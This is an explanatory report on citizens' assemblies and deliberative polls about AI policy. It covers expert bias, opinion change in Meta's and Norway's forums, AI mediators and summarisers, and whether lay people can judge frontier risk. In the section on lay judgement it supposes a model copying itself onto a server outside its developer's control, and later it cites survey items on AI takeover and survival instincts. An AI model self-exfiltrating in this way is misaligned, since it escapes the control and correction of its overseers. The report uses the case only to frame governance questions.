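Independent witnesses are especially hard to find on AI, because many researchers outside the AI companies receive money from them or may later work for them. *Working the Refs*, an investigation by the watchdog Tech Transparency Project, examines scholars who advised the US congressman Ro Khanna on AI. It reports that a law professor at Khanna's roundtable counted Meta among his consulting clients, and that another participant announced a move to Google DeepMind days after the event. A citizens' panel would want to know about such ties before deciding how far to rely on an expert's advice, though the ties don't show that the advice was wrong.

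A public institution can also have this conflict of interest. The main expert at EPFL's assembly was Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, which organised the event and helped pay for it. His introduction covered open AI models and Swiss initiatives. Members later proposed lasting public funding for AI research, and their examples included EPFL and Apertus, a Swiss open language model that EPFL helped develop. They may well have wanted this anyway, since EPFL is one of the country's best-known universities. They also rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, which shows that they did not feel pushed, but not whether they would have made the same request after an introduction by someone with nothing to gain from it.

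Organisers should disclose each witness's employer, funders and recent clients rather than exclude everyone with a tie to a developer, which would remove many of the people who know how the systems work. They should never present someone with a direct interest as the neutral expert. They could also pay witnesses, which none of the ten projects that Roberts and colleagues examined did. Without payment, an independent researcher gives up a Saturday unpaid, while a company's policy officer may attend as part of the job.

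Balance is also difficult because experts on AI do not divide into two sides. The Scottish juries heard two witnesses in favour of wind farms, two against and one meant to be neutral. An organiser who copied this for AI might invite two people from industry and two critics who study discrimination by algorithms. The panel would look balanced, but nobody on it would argue that future systems could escape human control. If both critics were instead worried about catastrophe, the jury might hear little about welfare claimants or workers whom software already treats unfairly. Some experts take both dangers seriously, but they still disagree about which deserves more of the limited time in a weekend.

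Organisers cannot settle that dispute neutrally, because any timetable implies a position on it. They can tell members about it, give each camp a comparable slot and let the two question each other. Members can then decide how to spend the remaining sessions.

### How easily experts steer a panel

Researchers in Finland tested the influence of experts in March 2021, at an online mini-public on measures against COVID-19. They divided 70 participants into two groups of 35. One group questioned a legal scholar and a social scientist on the first day and two health experts on the second. The other group questioned them in the opposite order. The researchers expected the health experts to increase support for restrictions, the other pair to reduce it, and whichever pair spoke first to have the greater effect.

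The order made almost no difference by the end. The researchers combined opinions on five restrictions, such as closing schools, into a scale from 0 to 50. Support rose slightly in both groups, with no significant difference between them, and the worsening epidemic probably caused part of the rise.

However, there was one clear shift after the first day, when the group that had heard only the health experts was more in favour of binding rules instead of recommendations. The shift disappeared once the group had heard the legal scholar and the social scientist. The choice of experts also affected what people asked about. Participants asked the health experts about vaccines and virus variants. They asked the other two experts most of their questions about the harm done by restrictions.

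The experiment is reassuring about the order of speakers, though with 35 people in each group it could have missed a modest effect. It is less reassuring about leaving a viewpoint out, because both groups had heard everyone by the end. The reversal on binding rules suggests that hearing a balance of witnesses protected the participants, and a panel that heard only one side would lack that protection. Participants had also lived with the restrictions for a year, whereas people who have never thought about an AI system escaping control have less experience to weigh against what an expert tells them.

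The control group in Meta's forum can help show the effect of the whole event, but not of the briefing alone, because all the participants had the same briefing. To measure the briefing's effect, organisers would have to give different versions to different rooms, which they could do cheaply in an online event with over a thousand people.

### Facilitators, software and the final text

Facilitators influence a discussion by deciding who speaks, when to move on and which remarks to write down. The organisers usually hire and train the facilitators. Using several and rotating them between tables limits any one facilitator's influence, and observers can watch for steering.

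Software can replace the facilitator, as Stanford's platform did in Meta's forum. The platform treated every room alike, which removed the risk of a facilitator favouring opinions they shared. But it also moved each group through the list of proposals, so the people who wrote the agenda controlled the pace too. Democracy Technologies observed long silences because speakers did not realise they could end their turns early, and some people kept their cameras off and said nothing despite repeated prompts. A human facilitator would probably have dealt with both problems.

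Whoever writes down a panel's conclusions has a last chance to alter them. EPFL's organisers edited the proposals on a large screen in front of the members, who approved the exact wording. In a Deliberative Poll, the researchers write the report and decide which results to emphasise. But Chang and colleagues published the ratings for each proposal and country, so readers can check the emphasis.

Paris went further and brought officials into the drafting. Members of its permanent citizens' assembly met politicians and civil servants three times and turned 43 ideas on homelessness into a bill with 20 measures, which the city council adopted in July 2024. Claudia Chwalisz, the founder of DemocracyNext, argues in *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* (Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues) that such joint work prevents officials from diluting recommendations later. But it also gives officials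 a chance to dilute them earlier. As a safeguard, the Paris members had to approve the final text, which they did unanimously.

### Language models as mediators

Google DeepMind has tested a system that takes over much of the drafting. Its developers named it the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each participant writes an opinion, and a language model produces many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each participant would rank them. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes how the system uses these predictions to hold a simulated election. Participants then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

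The developers, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, ran experiments with more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom. Just over 56 per cent of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). This is a modest lead for a system trained to win approval. More impressively, outside judges also rated its statements higher for quality, clarity and fairness, according to the abstract in Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation (Habermas Machine)*. Participants' opinions moved closer together, which did not happen when people exchanged views directly. Support for majority positions grew, but the revised statements included the minority's criticisms. A virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of residents produced similar results.

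Critics object more to the machine's goal than to how well it performs. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises several of their objections. Volpe points out that Habermas himself did not think discussion should be organised to produce consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that the choice of target, training data and voting method each builds in a view of what deliberation is for. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), which proposes a way to grade how democratic AI decisions are, credits the machine with encouraging reflection but calls it "a very controlled form of deliberation", because participants never deal with each other directly. This makes it hard for them to agree among themselves that the question is a bad one. On a question such as whether to halt a dangerous model, a government may learn more from an accurate account of the disagreement than from a statement that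 most people can accept.

Organisers are more likely to use ordinary language models to summarise what people have said, and these may treat minorities worse. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on 3,000 opinions, collected from 300 Americans on each of ten questions, and found that the summaries tended to under-represent minority views. The researchers trained another model to score the summaries, so the finding depends partly on that model's accuracy. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, gives the example of 10,000 comments on a transport plan, 200 of which concern one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary may fold those 200 into a general point about "community impact".

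A human note-taker can make the same mistake, but members can see who took the notes and complain. With thousands of contributions, even the organisers may not notice what the software has dropped. Private companies control most of these tools, and Weinberg notes that no international standard or certification exists for them. He recommends independently testing whether each tool preserves rare and dissenting views as well as human summarisers do, and banning those that fail from public deliberation. Participants should also see how the system classified their comments, so that they can correct it before the summary reaches decision-makers.

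## How deliberation changes opinions about AI

Without any briefing or discussion, most Americans were already uneasy about AI in 2026. In a survey published that October, 64 per cent of US adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace was about right and 8 per cent thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). A Quinnipiac University poll in September found 73 per cent somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data.

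These figures are good evidence of a general mood, because other pollsters get similar ones. YouGov (2026) put the share answering "too fast" at 71 per cent in May, and Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* put it at 63 per cent in February. Pew also let people answer "not sure", and 16 per cent did. Pew's share for "too fast" was almost the same as the October figure, but its shares for "about right" (19 per cent) and "too slow" (2 per cent) were well below October's. The two surveys were months apart, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that some people who call the pace "about right" have no firm view.

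A government can learn much less from such a poll about what to do. Someone who answers "too fast" may want a licensing system, a year's pause or just fewer chatbots in customer service. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), the October survey, eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control and protecting workers, and most also rated economic growth as highly important. Respondents could rate every goal highly, so the answers don't show how much growth they would give up for more control.

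People also give clear answers about things they have barely heard of. In the American Economic Liberties Project's *New Poll* (2026), 78 per cent of likely Colorado voters backed a ban on using personal data to set individual prices and wages, though nearly three quarters had heard little or nothing about the practice. The project is an advocacy group, but support for a ban might well stay high after a weekend of discussion, since the practice offers customers few obvious benefits. A Deliberative Poll could test whether it does.

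### Subtracting the control group's change

Fishkin held the first Deliberative Poll in the United Kingdom in 1994, according to Colorado Politics (2026). To isolate the effect of such an event, researchers subtract the control group's change from the participants' change:

Net change = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

This is called a difference-in-differences. Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots, which had 1,108 controls alongside its 1,545 participants, shows why the subtraction matters. On a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support), American participants rated the proposal to use past conversations without telling the user 5.11 before the forum and 4.15 afterwards. The American controls went from 5.14 to 4.77. The net change was

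(4.15 − 5.11) − (4.77 − 5.14) = −0.96 + 0.37 = −0.59.

The opinions of people who stayed at home also appeared to change, by nearly 40 per cent as much as the participants' did. They may have seen news about privacy, or the first survey may have started them thinking.

In the forum's best-known result, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose in the United States (49.8 to 54.4 per cent), Brazil (77.6 to 81.7), Germany (56.4 to 61.0) and Spain (65.8 to 74.6). But Chang and colleagues give control figures only for the proposals, so the net change on this question is unknown. If the share among American controls also rose by two points, which is quite possible, almost half the American effect would disappear.

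In Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*, Alice Siu of the Deliberative Democracy Lab attributes the rise in favourable views of AI to informed discussion and calls it especially notable among people new to AI. However, the share of American participants who had ever used ChatGPT or something similar also rose between the two surveys, from 59.5 to 71.3 per cent. Some of them may have warmed to AI because they tried a chatbot and liked it, which they could have done without a forum.

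### What changed in Meta's forum

The results for the proposals are firmer. Here are the net changes for six of them, with asterisks marking the statistically significant ones.

| What AI chatbots should do | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations, even if the user is not informed | −1.15* | −0.46 | −0.49* | −0.60* |
| Use past conversations if the user is informed | +0.05 | −0.39 | +0.90* | 0.00 |
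| Use past conversations if the user is informed and can delete them | +0.57* | +0.33 | +0.99* | +0.51* |
| Be as humanlike as possible, even if the user is not informed | −0.52* | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.42 |
| Be as humanlike as possible if the user is informed | +0.24 | +0.30 | +0.70* | −0.30 |
| Give standardised answers that do not rely on user data | +0.51* | +0.39 | +0.18 | +0.39 |

Participants turned against practices hidden from the user but became more willing to accept the same practices when the user knew about them and had some control. A poll on whether people trust chatbots with their data would not have revealed this sensible distinction.

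Most opinions changed little. Chang and colleagues compared 36 ratings in each of four countries and found that 30 of the 144 net changes were statistically significant, compared with about seven expected by chance. The United States had four and Spain had eleven. They argue that an unchanged opinion is also worth knowing, because the person kept it after hearing the arguments against it. That is fair, but the control groups had only about 240 to 360 people each, so some modest changes probably went undetected.

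Participants did not simply ask for the strictest rule on offer. Before the forum, 34 per cent of Americans wanted a chatbot to state that it was a bot in every reply. Only 19 per cent did afterwards, and more people preferred a reminder every few questions or a single notice at registration. They also came to see more benefits and more faults at once. Agreement that chatbots save companies time rose from 71 to 75 per cent, and agreement that they reproduce biases in their training data rose from 57 to 69 per cent. (These are the participants' own changes, with nothing subtracted.)

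Participants also remained far from expert. When asked what kind of data large language models are trained on, 19.5 per cent of Americans answered correctly before the forum and 24.4 per cent afterwards. Germans did best, at 41.3 per cent. A participant can have a reasonable view on chat histories without knowing this, but the knowledge would matter more in a discussion of copyright or dangerous capabilities.

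### Whether the two groups were still comparable

The subtraction works only if, without the forum, the participants' opinions would have changed as much as the controls' did. Researchers usually try to ensure this by assigning people to the two groups at random. But if many people then drop out of one group, the two may no longer be comparable.

Both of Meta's groups came from people who had told the polling firm YouGov they were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of them to the forum and kept 1,502 as controls. Of those invited, 38.9 per cent attended, while 73.8 per cent of the controls completed the second survey. Giving up a weekend takes much more commitment than filling in a survey, so the participants were probably more curious about AI, or had more free time, than the average control.

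If curious people are quicker to change their minds, the comparison has a problem, since some of them might have read about chatbots that month and shifted anyway. Simply liking AI more would not be a serious problem, because the calculation compares changes in opinion rather than levels. According to Stanford CDDRL's announcement, the control groups ensured that the outcomes accurately reflected the effects of deliberation, but turnout was too uneven to support such a strong claim.

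Before the forum, German participants and controls differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals. In the other countries they differed on between one and three, about what chance would produce. The largest net change in Germany, 1.01 points, concerned whether chatbots should rely mainly on sources from the user's own country. Participants rose from 5.32 to 5.80, but controls fell from 6.02 to 5.49, so more than half of the effect came from the controls, who had only taken two surveys. If the gap at the start was partly due to chance, the groups would have moved closer together anyway, and the calculation would count that as an effect of the forum.

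The American figures are more reliable than the German ones because the two American groups started with nearly the same opinions. However, of the people invited to the forum, the organisers gave the second survey only to those who attended. They could have removed most of the remaining doubt by surveying everyone they had invited. Comparing all the invited people with all the controls would understate the forum's effect, since most of the invited group missed it, but it would keep the original groups intact.

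### The Norwegian experiment

Norwegian researchers found larger changes when they asked about specific government decisions. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) describes two Deliberative Polls they held in June and September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. The polls covered three possible uses of AI by the authorities: deciding where to settle refugees, whom to release from prison on parole, and which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work. Each discussion group voted on which questions to put to the experts.

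The supplement to *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024) gives average support among 118 participants and 89 controls on a scale from 1 (oppose very strongly) to 7 (support very strongly).

| Use of AI | Participants, before and after | Controls, before and after | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling refugees | 4.28 to 5.22 | 4.19 to 4.26 | +0.88 |
| Parole | 3.58 to 4.49 | 3.49 to 3.42 | +0.97 |
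| Sick-leave meetings | 4.32 to 5.17 | 4.00 to 4.06 | +0.80 |

These are big changes for one day, and because the control group's views hardly moved, nearly all of the estimated effect comes from changes among participants. On parole, the average participant went from mild opposition to mild support. Parole was still the least popular of the three uses, which suggests that participants judged each use separately and did not just grow fonder of AI in general.

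The participants were better educated than typical Norwegians. The researchers started from a random sample of about 24,000 people and ended up with 207, including the controls. Of these, 61 per cent had higher education, compared with 36 per cent of those who did not take part. Reweighting the results by age, gender and county left them essentially the same. But the researchers did not weight by education, so the reweighting can't show whether less educated people would have changed their minds as much.

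Arnesen and colleagues link the rise in support to what participants learned. fAIrgov, the research project behind the experiment, reports in *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?* that knowledge of AI and support for its use have also risen together in Norwegian surveys since 2018. These findings don't prove that people oppose AI because they don't understand it.

Polls of Americans give reason to doubt this. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans were using AI more while their views of it became more negative. According to Pew Research Center (2026), 52 per cent of Americans in June 2026 felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 9 per cent felt more excited than concerned, almost the same as a year earlier. Using AI is not the same as studying it, but the Norwegians studied only three limited uses by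 public authorities, in a country where people may trust those authorities. Their reaction is weak evidence of how they would respond to learning more about job losses or AI-written propaganda.

### Information or discussion

Neither experiment can show whether the briefing, the experts or the discussion changed people's minds. If the briefing caused most of the change, governments could send one to everybody instead of holding meetings.

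*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. In the study, 4,088 Americans chatted with one of six AI models about proposals from earlier Deliberative Polls, including Meta's forum. A control group chatted with the models about travel. The conversations about the proposals lasted only about ten minutes on average, yet they tended to move opinions in the same direction as the Deliberative Polls had, while the travel chats did not. This makes it less likely that simply using a chatbot explains the changes in opinion on Meta's proposals, but it doesn't settle the question about AI's overall impact.

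If a ten-minute chatbot conversation changes opinions in roughly the same way as a weekend of deliberation with fellow citizens, information and arguments probably account for much of the change. Discussion among citizens may do more to bring their opinions closer together. In the original Deliberative Polls, opinions became less spread out and the gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed. After the chatbot conversations, opinions were slightly more spread out than before, although the difference from the control group was not statistically significant.

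Some of the opinion change usually credited to group discussion can happen earlier, while people are still thinking alone. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) describes an experiment in which some people reflected with the help of an AI system before joining a group discussion. Their opinions shifted by an average of 0.42 points on a seven-point scale before the discussion, compared with 0.24 in the control group, and by 0.55 points during it, compared with 0.70. The total shift was about the same in both groups.

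### More support for AI, for rules, or for both

If the uncorrected figures are right, Meta's participants became more favourable to AI. They also became more insistent that users should know about and control how a chatbot uses their data. These views are compatible. For example, a person may accept a chatbot that remembers conversations because it has a delete button.

The Norwegian results could show more or less support for AI, but not a demand for conditions, because the questions asked how far participants supported or opposed "opening up" three uses of it. Someone who wanted AI in parole decisions only if prisoners could appeal to a human would have had to choose a number between 1 and 7. Meta's participants could attach conditions to chatbots but not reject them altogether.

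An exercise built around a law has the opposite slant. Participants can say which legal duties they prefer, but the subject presents AI as something that needs regulating. In October 2025, Stanford ran a Deliberative Poll on Colorado's 2024 AI act, which covered software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. The poll, described in the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, had 202 participants and 273 controls from across the United States, and 52 participants and 67 controls from Colorado. Participants discussed consumer rights and the legal duties of companies that build or use such software. The lab's summary lists these topics but does not include how opinions changed. The Colorado group was also small. Even in a perfect random sample of 52, a result of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

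The legislature replaced the law soon afterwards, in May 2026, before it had taken effect. It had already postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 through *Senate Bill 25B-004* (Colorado General Assembly). Governor Jared Polis then appointed a working group. KUNC's *AI policy group makes recommendations* (2026) reported that the group had unanimously agreed on a new framework by March. Its members included the president of the state's Chamber of Commerce, according to TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*.

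Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains how the new law differs from the old one. The new law, which starts in January 2027, drops the specific duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination and relies on existing discrimination law instead. Companies that use the software no longer have to assess its impact in advance. They must still tell people about it and, if a decision goes against someone, offer a way to correct the data and get a human review. Neither Arnold & Porter nor KUNC mentions the Stanford poll in explaining the rewrite. The bargaining appears to have happened in the working group, which brought together industry, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts.

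Any results on the repealed duties are now of little direct use to Colorado's legislators, but results on human review would still be useful because that part survived. When a bill may change, organisers should ask participants about the underlying choices as well as the clauses, for instance whether they would rather have checks before a system goes into use or a right to complain afterwards.

Taking part can also make people more favourable to what they work on. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes online dialogues about how AI assistants should answer difficult questions. Afterwards, participants were more likely to think the public had useful insights on the subject. Support for a draft policy also rose every time people had rated its clauses one by one. The researchers took this as basic evidence of deliberation. It might equally reflect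 goodwill towards a text people have spent time on. A control group that rated a deliberately poor policy would help to distinguish these explanations.

Judging by Meta's forum and Norway, deliberation makes people somewhat more willing to accept particular uses of AI, and stricter about the conditions when the agenda lets them set any. Neither event dealt with the pace of AI development or the danger to human survival. It is unknown whether the 64 per cent who think AI is moving too fast would grow or shrink after a weekend of briefing, and support for a parole system doesn't help predict this.

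### Whether the changes last

Participants in Meta's forum and the Norwegian polls answered one survey before the event and another soon after, while the briefing was fresh. The results therefore don't show what they thought six months later.

Changes in opinion will probably fade somewhat, because participants go back to the same news, colleagues and arguments, and few will remember the details of a briefing on chat histories. Changes that rest on a new habit may last longer. For example, an American who first tried ChatGPT because of Meta's forum and kept using it would have continued to form opinions from experience.

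How much it matters whether participants keep their new opinions depends on what the deliberative poll is for. Fishkin wants to know what the public would think under good conditions, and the result still shows this if participants later change their minds, just as a jury's verdict is no worse if the jurors later forget the evidence. Lasting change matters more to a government that hopes for lasting public support. Even if participants keep their new opinions, everyone else still holds the opinions that ordinary polls record. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* suggests that media coverage and advocates could carry the participants' reasons to the wider public, though people would have much less time to think about them than the participants did.

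A third survey would be cheap compared with the event. It would have to include the control group, because AI changes so quickly that participants' opinions in 2024 would have reflected new products and scares as well as whatever they remembered from October 2023.

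## Whether lay citizens can judge frontier AI risk

Deliberation can change people's opinions about AI without making them better at judging it. How well lay people can judge AI risk depends on what organisers ask them to do, because "judging AI risk" can mean at least five different tasks. Suppose an AI company discovers that its newest model has copied itself onto a server outside the company's control.

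| Task | Question in this case |
|---|---|
| Estimating likelihood | How likely is it that models like this will cause a catastrophe? |
| Deciding on acceptable risk | How much risk may the company take, for what benefit, and who should bear it? |
| Diagnosing the incident | How did the model get out, and could it happen again? |
| Setting emergency powers in advance | What may the government do in the first days, and for how long? |
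| Reviewing conduct | Did the company and the regulator act properly? |

Diagnosing how a model escaped is the easiest task to rule out for lay citizens. Investigators need specialist skills and access to the company's logs, and they need to finish quickly. Citizens also have no special claim to do this work, because the answer does not depend on anyone's values.

Lay citizens have the strongest claim to judge how much risk is acceptable. An engineer cannot work out from knowledge of a model how many lives it is right to risk for faster medical research. Most of the people who would suffer the harm also do not make the decisions. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts judged vulnerability to be spread widely among users and the public, but placed most of the responsibility on frontier developers and the bodies that govern them.

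People can't judge how much risk is acceptable without some idea of how likely the harm is and what the benefits are. The French Citizens' Convention for Climate is an encouraging precedent, but its task was narrower. Its members worked out fair ways to meet an emissions target they had been given, and were not asked how much warming France should accept.

Organisers can partly avoid this difficulty by asking conditional questions, which members can answer without deciding which forecast is right. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, experts estimated the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median estimate was 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10 per cent if it progresses rapidly. An assembly could say what benefits, if any, would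 justify a 10 per cent risk, and whether its answer would change if both estimates were a tenth as large.

### The mathematics of majority voting

The oldest argument that groups judge well comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. It concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each of *n* voters (an odd number) independently has the same probability *p* of choosing correctly. The probability that the majority is right is then

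P = the sum, over every *k* greater than *n*/2, of C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. If *p* is 0.6, eleven people reach a correct majority about 75 per cent of the time, and 101 people about 98 per cent. If *p* is 0.4, the effect reverses. Eleven people are right only about 25 per cent of the time, and adding more makes things worse.

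Condorcet's jury theorem is little help in deciding what risk is acceptable, because people who disagree about how to weigh lives against benefits may not be making a mistake that a majority could correct. It applies better to estimating likelihood or diagnosing an incident, but it assumes that people judge independently. Members of an assembly read the same briefing and hear the same witnesses, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

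Suppose, for illustration, that the briefing has an 80 per cent chance of being sound and a 20 per cent chance of being misleading. Each member has a 70 per cent chance of being right if it is sound and a 20 per cent chance if it is misleading, which makes 60 per cent overall (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6). Eleven members then reach a correct majority about 74 per cent of the time, almost as often as before. But 101 members do so only about 80 per cent of the time instead of 98, and a larger assembly would do no better, because the majority will almost always be wrong when the briefing is misleading.

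Briefings are still worthwhile. People who have read nothing about an unfamiliar subject may do no better than a coin toss, so a briefing that is usually sound is worth the loss of independence. But that loss means that, beyond a modest size, an organiser who wants a more accurate answer should spend money on checking the briefing rather than on adding members. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) considers assemblies' major weakness to be their dependence on sponsors and committees, who choose the experts and priorities.

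### Whether diversity beats ability

Hélène Landemore, who wants assemblies chosen by lot to take over much of the work of parliaments, relies on a different mathematical result, which Lu Hong and Scott Page summed up as "diversity trumps ability." They proved that, under certain conditions, a varied group of problem-solvers does better than a group of the best individuals. Landemore argues that a large group of ordinary citizens will think in more varied ways than a small group of experts, and will therefore tend to decide better.

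Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives a small example that satisfies the theorem's conditions. There are four possible answers to a problem, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, worth 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. Three people (the names are added here) can each make certain improvements:

- Ann can turn *a* into *b* and *c* into *d*.
- Ben can turn *b* into *c*.
- Carl can turn *a* into *b*.

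Ann does best alone, reaching an average value of 0.75 from a random starting point, against about 0.69 for each of the others. But starting from *a*, Ben helps her more than a second Ann would, because his skills are different, even though he is weaker overall. Two people with exactly Ann's skills both get stuck at *b*, while Ann and Ben together go from *a* to *b*, then to *c*, then to *d*.

However, Ben and Carl also differ from each other, and they get stuck at *c* because only Ann can take the last step. Romaniega concludes that the theorem depends on having someone able enough to make progress where the others cannot. An assembly of people with varied lives but no knowledge of AI might lack such a person on a technical question, except among the witnesses.

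In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson had earlier called Hong and Page's arguments "fundamentally flawed". As Romaniega explains, she pointed out that the theorem holds only if no two answers are equally good, a condition Hong and Page had not stated. If two answers tied, one member might keep changing the first into the second while another changed it back, and the group would never reach the best one. Other scholars have defended Hong and Page's work, mainly the computer simulations, which Thompson also criticised.

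Adding the missing condition repairs the theorem, but its other assumptions are a bigger obstacle to using it for AI policy. It assumes that everyone ranks the answers in the same order and that nobody makes an answer worse. In discussions of AI risk, people disagree about what a good outcome would be, and a confident speaker can persuade a group to abandon a sensible view. A more modest case for diversity does not depend on the theorem. A nurse, a benefits claimant and a lorry driver know different things about how an AI failure would affect people, some of which a panel of AI researchers could easily miss.

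### What lay people know and how well they forecast

Research on mini-publics in general is fairly encouraging. Kyi and colleagues cite studies that found deliberation to be high-quality and hard for elites to manipulate. The evidence on technical knowledge of AI is weaker. Participants in Meta's 2023 forum reached sensible views on personal data while knowing little about how language models work. It is unclear how far this finding extends to frontier risk, where a good rule may depend on whether a particular safety test works.

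Forecasting is harder still. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored their answers to the first 38 questions with known outcomes. A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored only at about the third percentile of tournament participants. The public's estimates also depend heavily on how the question is phrased. The median estimate of existential risk was 5 per cent with one phrasing and 1 in 15 million with another.

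The specialists did not forecast AI progress well, though. An AI system achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6 per cent, and superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change. Those who were more accurate in the short run did not hold consistently different views on existential risk from those who were less accurate. A government can therefore expect better forecasts from specialists than from citizens on questions that resolve within a few years, but nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction.

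Lay people are sometimes less alarmed than experts. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median estimate was 35 per cent among the public, 62 per cent among experts and 70 per cent among superforecasters. In the earlier tournament, taking the median of many specialists' forecasts improved accuracy considerably, as Condorcet's reasoning would suggest. But if most members of the public underestimate a danger, the median of their forecasts will also be too low.

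### Putting extreme risk to the public

*Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), from the American non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, describes an online exercise in which a representative sample of 1,000 Americans ranked priorities for AI safety in June 2023. The topics ranged from chatbot romance to AI takeover. OpenAI had agreed with the non-profit to consider the results and respond. Participants chose between pairs of statements, each naming something that might make AI safe for the public, and could add statements of their own. They wrote 44 of the 136 statements in the final pool, including the five that scored highest.

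The project sorted the statements into 15 categories. Oversight, public understanding and governance ranked highest. "Advanced AI", which covered systems taking over or developing survival instincts, ranked sixth overall and third among specific harms, behind misuse and unreliable performance. So the public gave more weight to dangers that were easier to picture, but did not dismiss extreme risk.

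The statement "AI models are dangerous and should be regulated like nuclear weapons" scored third lowest. The only two statements below it called for letting AI "run wild" and for letting it speak as freely as people do. The low score does not necessarily mean that participants rejected the strictest approach, because the statement makes two claims, and a person who wanted strict licensing might have disliked the comparison to nuclear weapons. Moderators had also removed a statement that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI" at all, on the grounds that the project could not act on it, so the ranking cannot show how many participants would have agreed with it.

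Participants voted alone, without briefings or group discussion, so the exercise was not a mini-public. Six of them later joined a roundtable with OpenAI. One worried that AI would make every decision better than people do, that governments and others would rely on it, and that people would lose control over their lives. Some AI researchers have much the same fear, and this participant expressed it without their technical vocabulary. OpenAI replied that over-reliance on AI needed more thorough evaluation and pointed to its existing work, but did not name any decision it would change.

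An event at Harvard in March 2026 shows how quickly newcomers' views can change when they hear the argument that AI could cause human extinction. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after the event, which lasted about an hour. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that advanced AI threatens to kill everyone. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him, and the audience asked questions. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies develop AI largely unimpeded, rose from the 40–60 per cent band to the 60–80 per cent band.

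Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Confidence also rose most among the newcomers. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had revised their beliefs and felt clearer about them, but a persuasive speaker would have the same effect even if he was wrong.

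The audience had chosen to attend and there was no control group, so the size of the shift is weak evidence about the wider public. The difference between newcomers and experts matters more for assemblies, because a lottery will mostly select newcomers. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5 per cent. A panel that heard first from one of those researchers might have shifted the other way.

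### Experts who argued for eight weeks

If discussion reliably led people to the truth about AI catastrophe, it should work best for well-informed people with plenty of time. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group were all experts, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by people in the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, debated online and by video, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds.

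According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The debate may have contributed little even to the worried group's small fall, since three of the six members who lowered their estimates credited new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published the work in a risk journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

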